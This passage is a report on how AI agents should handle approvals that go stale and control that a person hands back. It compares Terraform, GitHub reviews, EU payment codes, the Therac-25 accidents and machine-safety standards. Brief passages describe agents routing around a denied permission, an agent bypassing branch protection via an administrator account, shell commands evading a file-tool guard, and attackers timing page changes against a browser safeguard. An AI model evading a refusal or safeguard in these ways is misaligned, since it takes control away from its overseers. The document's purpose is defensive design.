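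the actions authorised in the latest decision minus those the agent has completed. Suppose the manager approves payments to three suppliers and withdraws the second after the first has gone out. The agent should make only the third payment, and it doesn't need a new approval for it if nothing relevant has changed.

### Terraform refuses an old plan

HashiCorp's tool Terraform sets up and changes cloud servers according to configuration files. A team can save a plan of the intended changes, review it and apply it later. According to HashiCorp's *Command: apply*, the saved file contains the final set of actions for Terraform to take.

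Terraform also keeps a record of what it manages, called its *state*. Each snapshot of the state has a lineage, which identifies the series it belongs to, and a serial, a number that rises with every new snapshot. A reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains how Terraform uses them. With example numbers, it works like this:

1. Terraform saves a plan together with the lineage and serial of the current snapshot, here serial 41.
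2. A reviewer approves the plan.
3. A colleague applies a different change, which creates snapshot 42.
4. Someone tries to apply the saved plan. Terraform fetches the latest snapshot and compares both fields.
5. The serials differ, so Terraform refuses with the error "Saved plan is stale".

The team then has to make and review a new plan. Applying a plan also changes the state, which can make that same plan stale. In the thread *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user reports that a plan apparently failed partway and that its file was still stale afterwards. Its staleness keeps the team from repeating the part that had already succeeded.

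The check can miss changes made outside Terraform. As the blog post *terraform apply when external change happens* (2021) explains, it tests whether Terraform's state data has changed. If an engineer enlarges a server through the cloud provider's website, the serial stays the same until Terraform updates its record, so the old plan still passes. A new plan would probably reverse the engineer's change, because Terraform plans to bring such resources back in line with the configuration, according to a HashiCorp support article. The reviewer therefore has to notice that the new plan would undo a colleague's work.

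Without a saved plan, Terraform makes a new one and asks for approval before applying it. The "-auto-approve" option skips this request, so an agent that uses it applies a new plan that nobody has reviewed.

### Code reviews and payment codes

On GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, a *pull request* proposes a set of changes. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that records the changes a reviewer approves. If the changes later differ, GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, warns in its recommendation *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that without the setting, a developer could get one piece of code approved and then add another.

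The approval can lapse even if the pull request's author does nothing. GitHub compares the proposed code with the *merge base*, the last commit it shares with the branch it will join. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that the setting now also dismisses approvals if the merge base changes after the review. An approval also counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it.

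By default, these rules don't apply to administrators, so an agent working under an administrator's account may be able to bypass them. Teams can also choose a milder rule, under which old approvals still count if someone other than the person who last changed the code approves the latest version. GitHub presents this as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, but considers it safer to dismiss old approvals if a team is worried about unapproved code.

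EU law has a similar rule for online payments. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), payers generally confirm a payment with at least two elements, such as a password and a phone. This produces an authentication code that the payment provider may accept only once. Article 5 requires the provider to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to make the code specific to both, so that changing either invalidates the code.

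Whether this would have stopped the €400 payment depends first on how the bank identifies the payee. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, says the regulation doesn't specify how, and that a bank can use the account number, for example. If the account number were then changed, a code tied to it would fail, but a code tied only to the name "Meyer Heating" might still work.

Whether the rule helps also depends on when the agent contacts the bank. The manager approved the payment in the company's own software at 10:01. If the agent first contacted the bank at 10:03, the bank would issue a code for the new account, and the rule would help only if whoever confirmed the payment noticed the different number.

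A payer can also confirm several payments at once, using a code specific to their total amount and the list of payees. As the rule is worded, moving €100 from one payee to another would change neither the total nor the list. An agent's approval for a batch should therefore record the amount for each payee. New EU payment rules are close to adoption, but most won't apply until late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

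### Taking over and handing back

People sometimes take control from an agent for a few steps. An agent that operates a browser may ask its user to log in, or the user may interrupt it to correct a mistake. When the user hands back control, the page may differ from the one the agent last saw.

Products differ in what they let the agent see while the user has control. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes a product that OpenAI has since replaced with ChatGPT Work. That agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which protected passwords. Once it had control again, it tried to continue "from the prior workflow state". Bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer, takes a screenshot of every action the user performs. Its documentation advises users to explain their clicks in the chat.

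Google's Gemini in Chrome may ask the user to take over to complete a purchase, accept terms of service or create an account. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains how to take over a task and give it back, but not what the agent sees during the takeover or what it does first afterwards. In Gemini Agent, a separate Google product, the user gives the task back by first ending control and then tapping "Resume", according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*.

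Suppose an agent is booking a hotel for 12 to 14 May, and its user has approved a price of €400. The agent asks the user to log in. While logged in, the user sees that the dates are wrong and changes them to 13 to 15 May, and the price rises to €430. The user then hands back control. If the agent continues from its earlier state, it may change the dates back, or it may confirm the new booking and put the old dates in the calendar. A safer sequence is:

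1. The agent cancels any action it planned before the takeover.
2. It looks at the page again and compares it with what it last saw.
3. It states its next step and what has changed: "The booking is now for 13 to 15 May and costs €430 instead of €400. Shall I confirm it?"
4. It waits for an answer, because the booking no longer matches the approval.

The user clearly wanted the new dates, but may not have noticed the price. They might have handed back control only to show that they had finished logging in. By restating the next step, the agent lets the user correct a misunderstanding and ties the new approval to the current booking. The agent doesn't need to record the user's password, because it only has to look at the page after the takeover. If the user did something that left no trace on the page, such as phoning the hotel, the agent can find out only by asking.

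A small test in *Nexus* (2026), which presents a system for running agents on different devices, shows why checking again before acting matters. An agent saw a page with option A selected, and another program then switched it to B. Without a safeguard, the agent meant to act on A but acted on B. The safeguard refuses actions based on an observation that a newer one has replaced. It blocked both such attempts before they had any effect, though two attempts are very little evidence. The safeguard also doesn't watch the page continuously, so it can't detect a user's change if nobody records a new observation after the user takes over.

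The agent may also have an action in progress when the user takes over. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) notes that takeover works well only if the system handles such actions properly. If the agent has just clicked "Confirm" and the user clicks it again, they may book two rooms. The coding agents described by Pang and colleagues handle a related problem after an interruption by rebuilding the current state from the project's records, then checking whether an effect already exists before trying to produce it.

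Researchers have begun to measure how people intervene and hand control back to agents. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines a *handback rate* based on whether the agent takes at least one more action after a person intervenes. This measure doesn't distinguish an agent that checks the environment again before acting from one that continues with its old plan.

### When people stop reading the requests

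Asking for approval more often can make each approval less meaningful. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews older research on consent dialogs, which found that people accept them by habit when they look like familiar standard text.

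The available numbers measure this only indirectly. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, and 31 of these involved prompts that didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. That figure is the company's own count, and it doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

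Asking less often also has drawbacks. Permission to "always allow" an action covers later versions of it that nobody has seen. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to asking the user was often to have a language model review the requests, and users may have little or no control over that model.

A better answer is to cancel an approval only when a relevant change occurs. Suppose a team approves 40 actions a day. In 12 cases, someone changes a record the agent has read before it acts, but only one of these changes affects the decision. If every change cancels the approval, the team has to answer 12 extra requests instead of one, and the one that matters is easier to miss. Here is how the rule might work for the payment to Meyer Heating:

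| Change after the approval | New approval needed? |
|---|---|
| The supplier's phone number | No |
| The layout of the bank's website | No |
| The amount falls to €350 | No, if the manager approved "up to €400" |
| The supplier's account | Yes |
| The company blocks the supplier | Yes, from someone who may override the block |

The three precedents require new approval after different kinds of change. Terraform rejects a saved plan after any recorded change to its state, even one to an unrelated server. GitHub checks for changes to the proposed code and its merge base. The EU rule covers only changes to the amount or payee, which places little burden on payers, but an authentication code would stay valid if the company blocked the supplier. The regulation also allows providers to skip full confirmation for payees on a trusted list and for later payments in a series with the same amount and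 payee. Creating or amending the list or series requires full confirmation.

If the agent decides which changes are relevant when it is about to act, it effectively decides whether it needs permission. Zhang and colleagues have a similar concern about EffectMatch, so they don't let the agent define its own approved result. It is safer to set the conditions for an approval when the person gives it. A program can then compare accounts and amounts, and the agent can ask the person about any change the conditions don't cover.

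People can also approve a result instead of a list of steps. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that users specify what must be true at the end and what must stay untouched. The manager might approve "invoice 118 paid once, with €400 going to the account ending in 111, and no other payments made". The agent could then navigate a redesigned banking website without asking again, but it couldn't pay a different account.

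When a new approval is needed, the request should state what has changed, such as "The supplier's account changed from 111 to 222 at 10:02." This gives the manager something specific to judge, whereas a second copy of the original request looks like one they have already answered.

A refusal has to be specific too. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a person denies permission. That helps if the person only wanted to protect a certain file, but not if they objected to the goal. If the manager refuses to pay Meyer Heating by bank transfer because the invoice looks false, the agent shouldn't pay by card instead. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* therefore records forbidden effects as well as authorised actions, and counts a forbidden effect as a violation even if the agent later reverses it.

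## What do safety-critical control systems require after a person intervenes?

In a factory, a power grid or a hospital, a person may stop a machine, correct its settings or take over its controls. Engineers have written rules for what must happen before the machine carries on, and several require some form of re-verification or re-assertion. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, shows what can happen without such rules.

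### Eight seconds at Tyler

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed two fatal overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a far more intense electron beam, because a metal target in the beam's path converts the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the path for each mode. On 21 March 1986, a patient came in for electron treatment:

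1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit and moved on to the bottom of the screen. The software treated the entry as complete, read the mode and began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. All this took less than eight seconds.
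3. One part of the software moved the turntable to the position for electrons, following the correction. The beam settings still followed the original entry.
4. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready", and the operator turned on the beam.
5. The machine shut down with the message "Malfunction 54" and reported a treatment pause. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202.
6. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine fired again with the same settings. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was just getting up to fetch help.

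The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations indicated that the patient may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads on a small spot in less than a second. The patient died five months after the treatment. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later.

While setting the magnets, the software checked for corrections only at the start. A delay routine ran once for each magnet and checked for edits only while a flag was set. The first run cleared the flag, so later runs ignored any edit. The screen still showed the corrected mode because the display and the beam settings used different copies of the information. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, "verified" meant only that the values typed at the console matched those the operator had set by hand in the treatment room.

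The fault was hard to find because it appeared only when someone edited the entry quickly. The machine responded correctly to slower edits, so a slow, careful tester would have missed the fault. After the first accident, the manufacturer's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the hospital's physicist worked with the operator and discovered that it depended on editing speed, though even he needed practice to trigger it at will.

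### One key to carry on

The Therac-25 had two ways of stopping after an error. A "suspend" required a complete reset. After a "pause", the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P" once, and the previous settings stayed in effect (*The Operator Interface*). The operator could do this five times before the machine required a reset.

Frequent harmless stops had made pressing the key routine. The Tyler operator was used to the machine stopping or delaying treatment, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. According to a chronology published by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, Canada's radiation regulator had asked the manufacturer in November 1985 to change the machine so that a malfunction ended treatment and operators could not proceed with a single keystroke. The machine in Tyler still let them do so four months later.

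Making the operator re-enter the settings might have prevented the first patient's second exposure, but the first exposure came before anyone pressed "P". In the April accident, the patient died even though the operator ran to them after the first shutdown. A rule about resuming would not have prevented either initial overdose. Preventing them required a check, at the moment the beam came on, that the turntable and the beam settings belonged to the same mode.

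The older Therac-20 had such protection. Its software contained the same error, but separate electrical circuits stopped the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, new students who edited the settings in unusual ways blew fuses up to three times a week, but no patient received an overdose as a result.

The manufacturer's software repair was incomplete. According to Computing Cases, a site that teaches computer ethics, one change made the software clear its flag only after it had set all the magnets, so it would notice edits throughout the eight seconds. But *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* quotes a letter in which the US Food and Drug Administration warned that editing the prescription after giving the command to turn on the beam was also dangerous. The agency concluded that the machine also needed a hardware interlock to confirm the turntable's position before the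 beam came on. Unlike a software repair that addresses one cause of a mismatch, such an interlock works whatever the cause.

### Resetting is not starting

When someone presses a machine's emergency-stop button, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), also known as ISO 13850, requires the stop to override every other function and last until a person deliberately resets it. Until then, no start command may affect the operations it has stopped. The reset itself must not start the machine. IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, has the same rule. In the wording that ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* quotes, a reset "shall not restart the machinery but only permit restarting."

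ABB makes industrial controllers, and its manual describes a ready-made program block that puts the rule into practice:

1. A worker presses the emergency stop, and the block switches off its safety output, which the machine needs in order to run.
2. The worker releases the button. The output stays off, and the block signals that it needs a reset.
3. Someone presses the reset button, and the block switches the output back on.
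4. Someone gives a separate start command, and the machine moves.

In step 3, the block waits for the reset signal to change from off to on. If someone has taped the reset button down, the signal never changes, so the block reports an error and keeps the output off. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the standard's current version requires a monitored change of signal to prevent foreseeable misuse. A person therefore has to act at the time of the reset, because a signal left on from earlier doesn't count. However, ABB's block also has an automatic-reset setting that skips step 3. A designer who uses it must make sure the machine still waits for a start command.

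ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, applies similar rules to guards such as gates and light curtains. For example, closing a guard does not restart the machine, according to ANSI's *ISO 13849-1:2023*. If the designer's risk assessment calls for a manual reset, the reset button must be outside the danger zone, where the worker can see that nobody is inside. If part of the zone is out of sight, one solution is a second button inside the zone. The worker walks in, looks around and presses that button, then leaves and presses the outer one within a limited time. This makes the worker check that the zone is empty shortly before the machine restarts.

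IFA (2017), a German institute for workplace safety, describes the manual reset as an acknowledgement that people have left the area behind the guard. A closed gate is poor evidence of that, since a colleague may have closed it with somebody still inside. Drives and Controls' *New edition of ISO 14119* reports that, if a machine might start unexpectedly, the standard's 2024 edition requires gates that people can walk through to have a manual reset or a device that detects people.

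A person may reset an emergency stop only at the device where someone triggered it, not remotely from a control room, according to *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, a note from the safety equipment maker Pilz. This brings someone to the place where the problem occurred. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* says the machine's instructions must tell that person to inspect the machine before resetting.

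An exception allows certain guards to start the machine when they close. IFA notes that this is permissible only with guards designed for it under a further standard, ISO 12100. These guards typically protect machines too small for a person to fit behind the closed guard, so designers don't need a separate start command to ensure that nobody is inside.

Pausing an agent, clearing the pause and continuing the task could likewise be three separate steps. Suppose a user pauses an agent while it is sending invoices, then corrects a price and closes the pause window. Closing the window should only make the agent ready to continue. The agent should then re-read the price and wait for a command to send. The program around the model can enforce this without relying on the model, just as ABB's block needs no information about what the machine produces.

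### Locking the machine out, then trying to start it

An emergency stop isn't enough to protect someone who has to work inside a machine. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, requires employers to use *lockout* for such work (29 CFR 1910.147). Workers shut off the machine's energy sources and put locks on the switches and valves so that nobody can turn them back on.

The lock alone doesn't prove that the machine is de-energised. Someone may have locked the wrong switch, or air may remain in a pressurised line. Before starting work, workers therefore have to release or secure any stored energy and verify that the machine is isolated. A common test is to press the normal start button and check that nothing happens. A Washington State rule also requires a test if workers might touch parts that normally carry current.

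A single check may not be enough either. SAFTENG's *Understanding 1910.147(d)(5)(ii) (Reaccumulation of Energy)*, from a website for safety professionals, gives the example of a closed air valve that leaks. The pressure is safe when the worker checks, but builds up again during the repair. If stored energy could return to a dangerous level, the regulation requires workers to keep checking until they finish the job or the danger has passed. People can establish beforehand whether a machine's energy can return, and if it can't, only the first check is needed.

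Sometimes the agent is in the position of the worker. Suppose it has to reorganise a database table and first stops the program that imports new orders every few minutes. A supervising program that restores a recorded state may restart the import, so the agent should verify that the import has stopped and keep checking during the reorganisation.

At other times the agent is the machine, and a person needs protection from it. An engineer who wants to repair a configuration file by hand could ask the agent to leave it alone, but that is more like putting a sign on a switch than locking it. Withdrawing the agent's permission to write the file would be the lock. The engineer can then test the isolation by having the agent attempt a harmless change and checking that it fails. The test should cover every route to the file, just as isolating a machine means disconnecting every source of energy.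 Li and colleagues found that shell commands bypassed the guard in Claude Code's file tool, so an engineer who blocked only that tool would have left the agent able to change the file through the shell.

Lockout rules also determine who may restart a machine. Normally only the worker who put on a lock may remove it. When several people work on a machine, each adds a personal lock, so the machine stays off until they have all finished. An agent's pause button usually doesn't track who has paused it. If two colleagues pause an agent to edit the same spreadsheet, the first to finish may restart it while the other is still typing. The system could prevent this by recording each person's pause request, letting people withdraw only their own, and keeping the agent paused until every request is withdrawn.

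### Select, then operate

Power companies open and close circuit breakers in distant substations by sending commands over a network. A click on the wrong symbol could black out a district or put voltage on a line that a crew is repairing. DNP3 and IEC 61850, two communication standards for such equipment, therefore include a procedure called *select-before-operate*. The control room first sends a "select" command that names the breaker and the intended operation, and the device in the substation confirms the selection. The breaker moves only if the control room then sends a matching "operate" command within a set time.

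ManualsLib's *DNP ETHERNET PROTOCOL SETTINGS* reproduces the settings of a protective relay, a device that monitors a circuit and can open its breaker. If the control room selects "open breaker 7", for example, the relay allows ten seconds for the second DNP3 command to arrive. The codes in the table come from the documentation of Elipse, a maker of control software.

| Second command | Response |
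|---|---|
| Open breaker 7, after 4 seconds | The breaker opens (code 0) |
| Open breaker 7, after 14 seconds | Refused, because the time has run out (code 1) |
| Open breaker 8, after 4 seconds | Refused, because nobody selected breaker 8 (code 2) |

The refusals differ because after code 1 the operator may still want to open breaker 7 but has to check it again and reselect it, while after code 2 something has gone wrong with the command itself.

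A selection also restricts what the control room can do until the operation is sent. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* explains that DNP3 requires the next request after a "select" to be the "operate", so the company's software holds back its routine queries to that unit. Each unit can handle only one such sequence at a time. Long timeouts would delay the readings that operators rely on. The timeout is also adjustable in other equipment, including Rockwell Automation's controllers, according to the company's *Application Layer settings*.

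Select-before-operate protects mainly against choosing the wrong target and against acting on a selection that someone made and then forgot. It doesn't test whether opening the breaker is still a good idea. If an engineer at the substation reroutes power through breaker 7 during those ten seconds, the "operate" command still matches the selection. Other safeguards have to cover that case. In IEC 61850, for instance, the sender of a command can request that the device check its *interlocks*, rules such as never connecting a line that a crew has earthed. The relay in the example also accepts a "direct operate" command that needs no selection, so the two-step procedure protects an operation only if the company has made it compulsory for that operation.

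An agent could use the same procedure before deleting a folder or sending a payment. The tool would reply to the first request with the exact target it had identified, for example "47 files in /projects/archive, last changed today by R. Singh", and act only on a matching second request. The time limit between the two requests would need to be chosen carefully, because a single reasoning step can take longer than ten seconds, and a limit like the relay's would often run out while the model considered the reply. Ordinary code could easily meet the limit by sending the second request automatically, but then neither the model nor a person would have considered the reply.

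### Commands that expire

Air traffic controllers send some clearances to aircraft as text, by controller–pilot data link. The network occasionally delays a message, so a clearance that was safe when sent may be dangerous when it arrives. Suppose that at 10:00 a controller clears a flight to climb to 37,000 feet and gets no reply. At 10:05 the controller assigns that altitude to another aircraft. At 10:07 the first clearance reaches the cockpit, with nothing to show that it is late.

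A *latency check* catches this. Each message carries the time it was sent, and the aircraft's equipment compares that with the time it arrived. If the difference exceeds a limit set by the ground, some equipment rejects the message and notifies the controller, while other equipment displays it with a warning. The crew then confirm the clearance with the controller before following it. With a five-minute limit, the clearance at 10:07 would fail the check.

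The check measures how old a message is, which is a rough guide to whether it still applies. A clearance that arrives after twenty seconds passes even if another aircraft has just made an emergency descent into the same airspace. A message that took eight minutes may still be valid. The check is useful because the aircraft can apply it without knowing anything about the other traffic. Like a lease, it needs synchronized clocks.

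An agent's queue of approved work could carry the same information. If a manager approves a batch of emails on Friday afternoon and the mail service is down until Monday, the program would compare the approval and sending times and return the emails to the manager, because some may refer to a meeting that has already happened.

Remote-controlled vehicles follow a stricter rule and may move only while they keep receiving permission. Under the European Union's new Machinery Regulation, remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time, if the driver loses control, or if it detects a fault in a safety-related part. Losing the connection therefore stops the machine, whereas an aircraft's crew may act on the last thing they received, which is why a late clearance can do harm.

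The regulation also covers machines that drive themselves under remote supervision. The supervisor may start or stop such a machine, or move it to a safe position, only while they can see its movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not operate. These rules become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), so there is no record yet of how well they work. They are stricter than most arrangements for agents, in which a user can press "Resume" on a phone without seeing what the agent is about to change.

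### From 40 percent to 60 percent

In a chemical plant or a heating system, people often take over a control without stopping anything. Take a controller that heats water by opening and closing a steam valve. Its target, called the *setpoint*, is 70 °C. A common type of controller calculates the valve's opening u, in percent, as

u = K·e + I.

Here e is the setpoint minus the measured temperature. K sets how strongly the controller reacts, and in this example it is 1 percentage point per degree. I is a running correction that rises while the water is too cold and falls while it is too hot. The water has settled at 70 °C with the valve at 40 percent, so e is 0 and I is 40.

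At 10:00 the incoming water turns unusually cold. The operator switches the controller from automatic to manual and opens the valve to 60 percent. By 10:20 the water has reached 74 °C, a little above the target, and the operator switches back to automatic.

In the simplest design, the controller has kept its correction of 40 from before the takeover. The error e is now 70 − 74 = −4, so the controller calculates

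u = −4 + 40 = 36.

The valve drops at once from 60 percent to 36, lower than before the operator touched it, although the incoming water is colder and needs more steam. The temperature will fall below 70 °C and stay there until the correction has built up again. The controller is using a correction that accumulated under conditions that ended at 10:00, even though its temperature reading of 74 °C is current. A controller that keeps adding up errors during manual operation can behave even worse, because its correction may grow without affecting the valve.

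The usual remedy is *output tracking*. While the operator has control, the controller keeps recalculating I so that its formula gives the valve's actual position:

I = 60 − (−4) = 64.

When the controller takes over, it calculates −4 + 64 = 60, and the valve doesn't move. Engineers call this a bumpless transfer. Because the water is still 4 degrees too hot, the correction then shrinks and the valve closes gradually until the water is back at 70 °C.

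Many controllers also offer *setpoint tracking*, in which the setpoint follows the measured temperature during manual operation. At 10:20 the setpoint is therefore 74 °C, the error is 0 and the correction is 60, so the valve stays at 60 percent. From then on, the controller holds the water at 74 °C.

| Design | Setpoint after the return | Valve at the moment of return | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
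| No tracking | 70 °C | Drops from 60% to 36% | The water gets too cold, then recovers |
| Output tracking | 70 °C | Stays at 60% | The water returns slowly to 70 °C |
| Output and setpoint tracking | 74 °C | Stays at 60% | The water stays at 74 °C |

In the last row, the setpoint has changed from 70 °C to 74 °C, the temperature when the operator switched back. The valve doesn't jump and no alarm sounds, because the temperature equals the setpoint. But nobody chose 74 °C, and if the operator had switched back five minutes earlier, the target might have become 72 °C. The operator has to enter 70 again to restore the original target. The controller then calculates −4 + 60 = 56, so the valve moves by only four points before it continues to close slowly.

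Setpoint tracking is sometimes right. If the operator had taken over because a customer wanted hotter water, 74 °C would be a reasonable first guess at the new target, and output tracking alone would undo the operator's work by gradually returning the water to the old target. The valve position and temperature are the same whether or not the operator wants a new target, so no choice of tracking can be right in both cases. A better display would show the old target beside the current temperature and have the operator choose one before the controller takes over.

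An agent that regains control after a user's takeover has the same three options. It can resume with calculations from before the takeover, keep its goal but plan from the current state, or treat the current state as its new goal. In the hotel booking described earlier, resuming with the old calculations might restore the wrong dates, and treating the current state as the goal might accept a higher price the user never noticed. Keeping the goal and planning from the current state is usually the best default, provided the agent also asks about any difference between that state and its original goal.

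### What an engineer can list in advance

These practices apply best to agents whose tasks resemble a machine's. IFA works through the design of a guillotine for cutting stacks of paper. IFA identifies three significant mechanical hazards, including the clamping bar crushing a hand, and describes six safety functions for the hazards that remain after the mechanical design. If someone reaches in, a light curtain interrupts the cut, and the knife and clamping bar then return automatically to their starting positions.

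DGUV's list of what designers must specify for each safety function includes the event that triggers it, the required reaction, the time allowed and the conditions for a restart. Comparing the guillotine with two agents shows that some of these are harder to specify for agents.

| Item | Paper guillotine | Agent that pays invoices | Agent that tidies a shared folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A hand breaks the light curtain | Someone changes the payee or the amount | Any edit, move, comment or phone call |
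| Required reaction | Interrupt the cut | Hold the payment | Depends on what the person meant |
| Safe state | Knife and bar in starting position | Invoice unpaid, payee and amount on display | Unclear if half the files have moved |
| Condition for restart | Nobody's hands near the knife, then a new command | A manager approves the current details | Depends on what changed |

Paying invoices is similar enough to running the guillotine that a program outside the model can apply most of the rules, but for the folder, somebody still has to interpret each change.

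A machine also usually receives a clear signal that a person has intervened, such as a button press, an opened gate or a switch turned from automatic to manual. At Tyler, the operator signaled by moving the cursor, but the software ignored it. In a shared document, a colleague intervenes by typing, which looks the same as ordinary work, so an agent may need to detect the intervention from version numbers or a change log before it can apply any rule about restarting. A team can narrow this difference by giving people an explicit way to intervene, such as a "hands off" mark on a file that the agent's tools must enforce.

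Even a clear stop signal may not make a system safe. ISO's emergency-stop standard exempts machines for which stopping would not reduce the risk. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave some customers in both systems and others in neither. Such an agent needs a planned stopping point, such as the end of the current batch, and people need to know that it will stop there rather than immediately. Work that the agent has handed to other programs, such as a job on another server, may continue after the agent stops.

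A model acting alone also can't reach the reliability that machine designers require. In IFA's analysis, the guillotine needs the highest of five performance levels, which means an average of less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours, or roughly 1,100 years of continuous running. Agents' error rates aren't measured per hour, but in the tests described earlier, agents often failed several percent of tasks or more. DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 standard contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. A developer who wants protection as reliable as machine designers require therefore has to build it into simple code or hardware around the agent, like the circuits around the Therac-20's software.

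Such protection still has to suit the people who use it. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition requires designers to give people as little reason as possible to defeat a safety function, and to consider early on whether people can do their work with it in place. Leveson and Turner's account of the Therac-25 shows why. The machine stopped so often without apparent harm that operators normally responded by pressing "P", so when it stopped after a massive overdose, the operator pressed "P" again.

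## How often should an agent check again, and what does checking cost?

Workers who lock out a machine have to repeat their safety check only if dangerous energy could build up again. An agent similarly has to decide before each action whether to check again. Checking takes time and money, so the decision depends on how likely a relevant change is and how much damage acting on outdated information would do.

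### The chance that an observation is stale

Suppose relevant changes arrive at random, on average r times an hour, and the gap between check and use lasts g hours. Divide the gap into n equal slices. If the slices are short, the chance of a change in any one of them is about rg/n, so the chance that all n pass without a change is (1 − rg/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−rg). The chance that the observation is stale at the moment of use is therefore

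P = 1 − e^(−rg).

With two relevant changes an hour, the formula gives these results:

| Gap | Chance that the observation is stale |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.006% |
| 10 seconds | 0.55% |
| 90 seconds | 4.9% |
| 10 minutes | 28% |
| 1 hour | 86% |

For short gaps, P is almost equal to rg, so halving the gap roughly halves the risk. If a decision relies on several records that change independently, their rates add up. With five records that each change twice an hour, r is 10 per hour, and the risk that at least one changes during a 90-second gap is 22 percent.

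An agent can estimate r from a change log by counting only the changes that would have made a precondition false. An hour with no changes is weak evidence that r is near zero, because a record that changes three times an hour on average will still go an hour without one about 5 percent of the time.

### Two cents against 200 dollars

Let L be the loss from acting on stale information and c the cost of a check. Let P₁ be the chance that the information is stale without the check, and P₂ the chance that it is stale despite the check. The agent should check again if

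(P₁ − P₂) · L > c.

Suppose a check costs $0.02 and shortens the gap from 90 seconds to 0.1 seconds. The agent is about to make either an irreversible payment, where a mistake costs $200, or a small edit that somebody can reverse for $0.10.

| | Irreversible payment | Reversible edit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a check | $9.75 | About half a cent |
| Expected loss with a check | $0.01 | Almost nothing |
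| Cost of the check | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Check again? | Yes | No |

With these figures, a check is worth paying for if a mistake would cost more than about $0.41. The rule also means the agent should check again before the payment once its information is about 0.3 seconds old, and before the edit once it is nearly seven minutes old. A single reasoning step takes longer than 0.3 seconds, so the payment always needs a fresh check.

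### Bursts and attackers

The formula assumes that changes arrive independently of each other and of the agent, but people's edits tend to cluster around the agent's work. An agent's comment on a document brings colleagues to it, and a deadline makes several people work on the same file at once. Suppose a file changes 16 times in an eight-hour day, or twice an hour. If all 16 changes fall in the hour when the agent is using the file, the chance of a change during a 90-second gap is 33 percent instead of 4.9 percent. Recent activity, such as whether anyone else has the file open, predicts this risk better than a daily average.

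The average rate of change is an even poorer guide to risk when an attacker chooses the moment of the change. At two changes an hour, the formula gives a 0.007 percent chance of a change in the 0.13-second gap that Jiang and colleagues' browser safeguard leaves. When they timed page updates to hit that gap, the agent went wrong in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of trials, roughly 30 to 40 times the formula's figure. An attacker can also keep trying, and at 0.3 percent per attempt, 500 attempts would give a 78 percent chance of at least one success.

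### A check that can't change the decision

A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) formalizes this for an agent whose tools may have deteriorated without its knowledge. Leaving aside the resources a check uses, knowing the tools' true condition never makes the expected result worse, but it doesn't improve the result if the same action is best whatever their condition. For example, an agent that should back up a folder whether or not a colleague has edited it gains nothing by looking for edits first.

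Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, show that an agent may also do best to hold back without checking. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a customer's stored address is out of date. A check costs $0.02 and gives the right answer 95 percent of the time, and postponing the delivery costs $1. Their formulas then give the following policy:

| Loss if the parcel goes to the wrong address | Cheapest choice |
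|---|---|
| Less than $2.42 | Send it without checking |
| $2.42 to $354 | Check, and send it if the check confirms the address |
| More than $354 | Postpone the delivery without making this check |

After the check confirms the address, there is still a 0.28 percent chance that it is wrong. For a $400 parcel, that is an expected loss of $1.10, which is more than the cost of postponing. No result of this check could justify sending the parcel, so the agent needs a more reliable one, such as a call to the customer.

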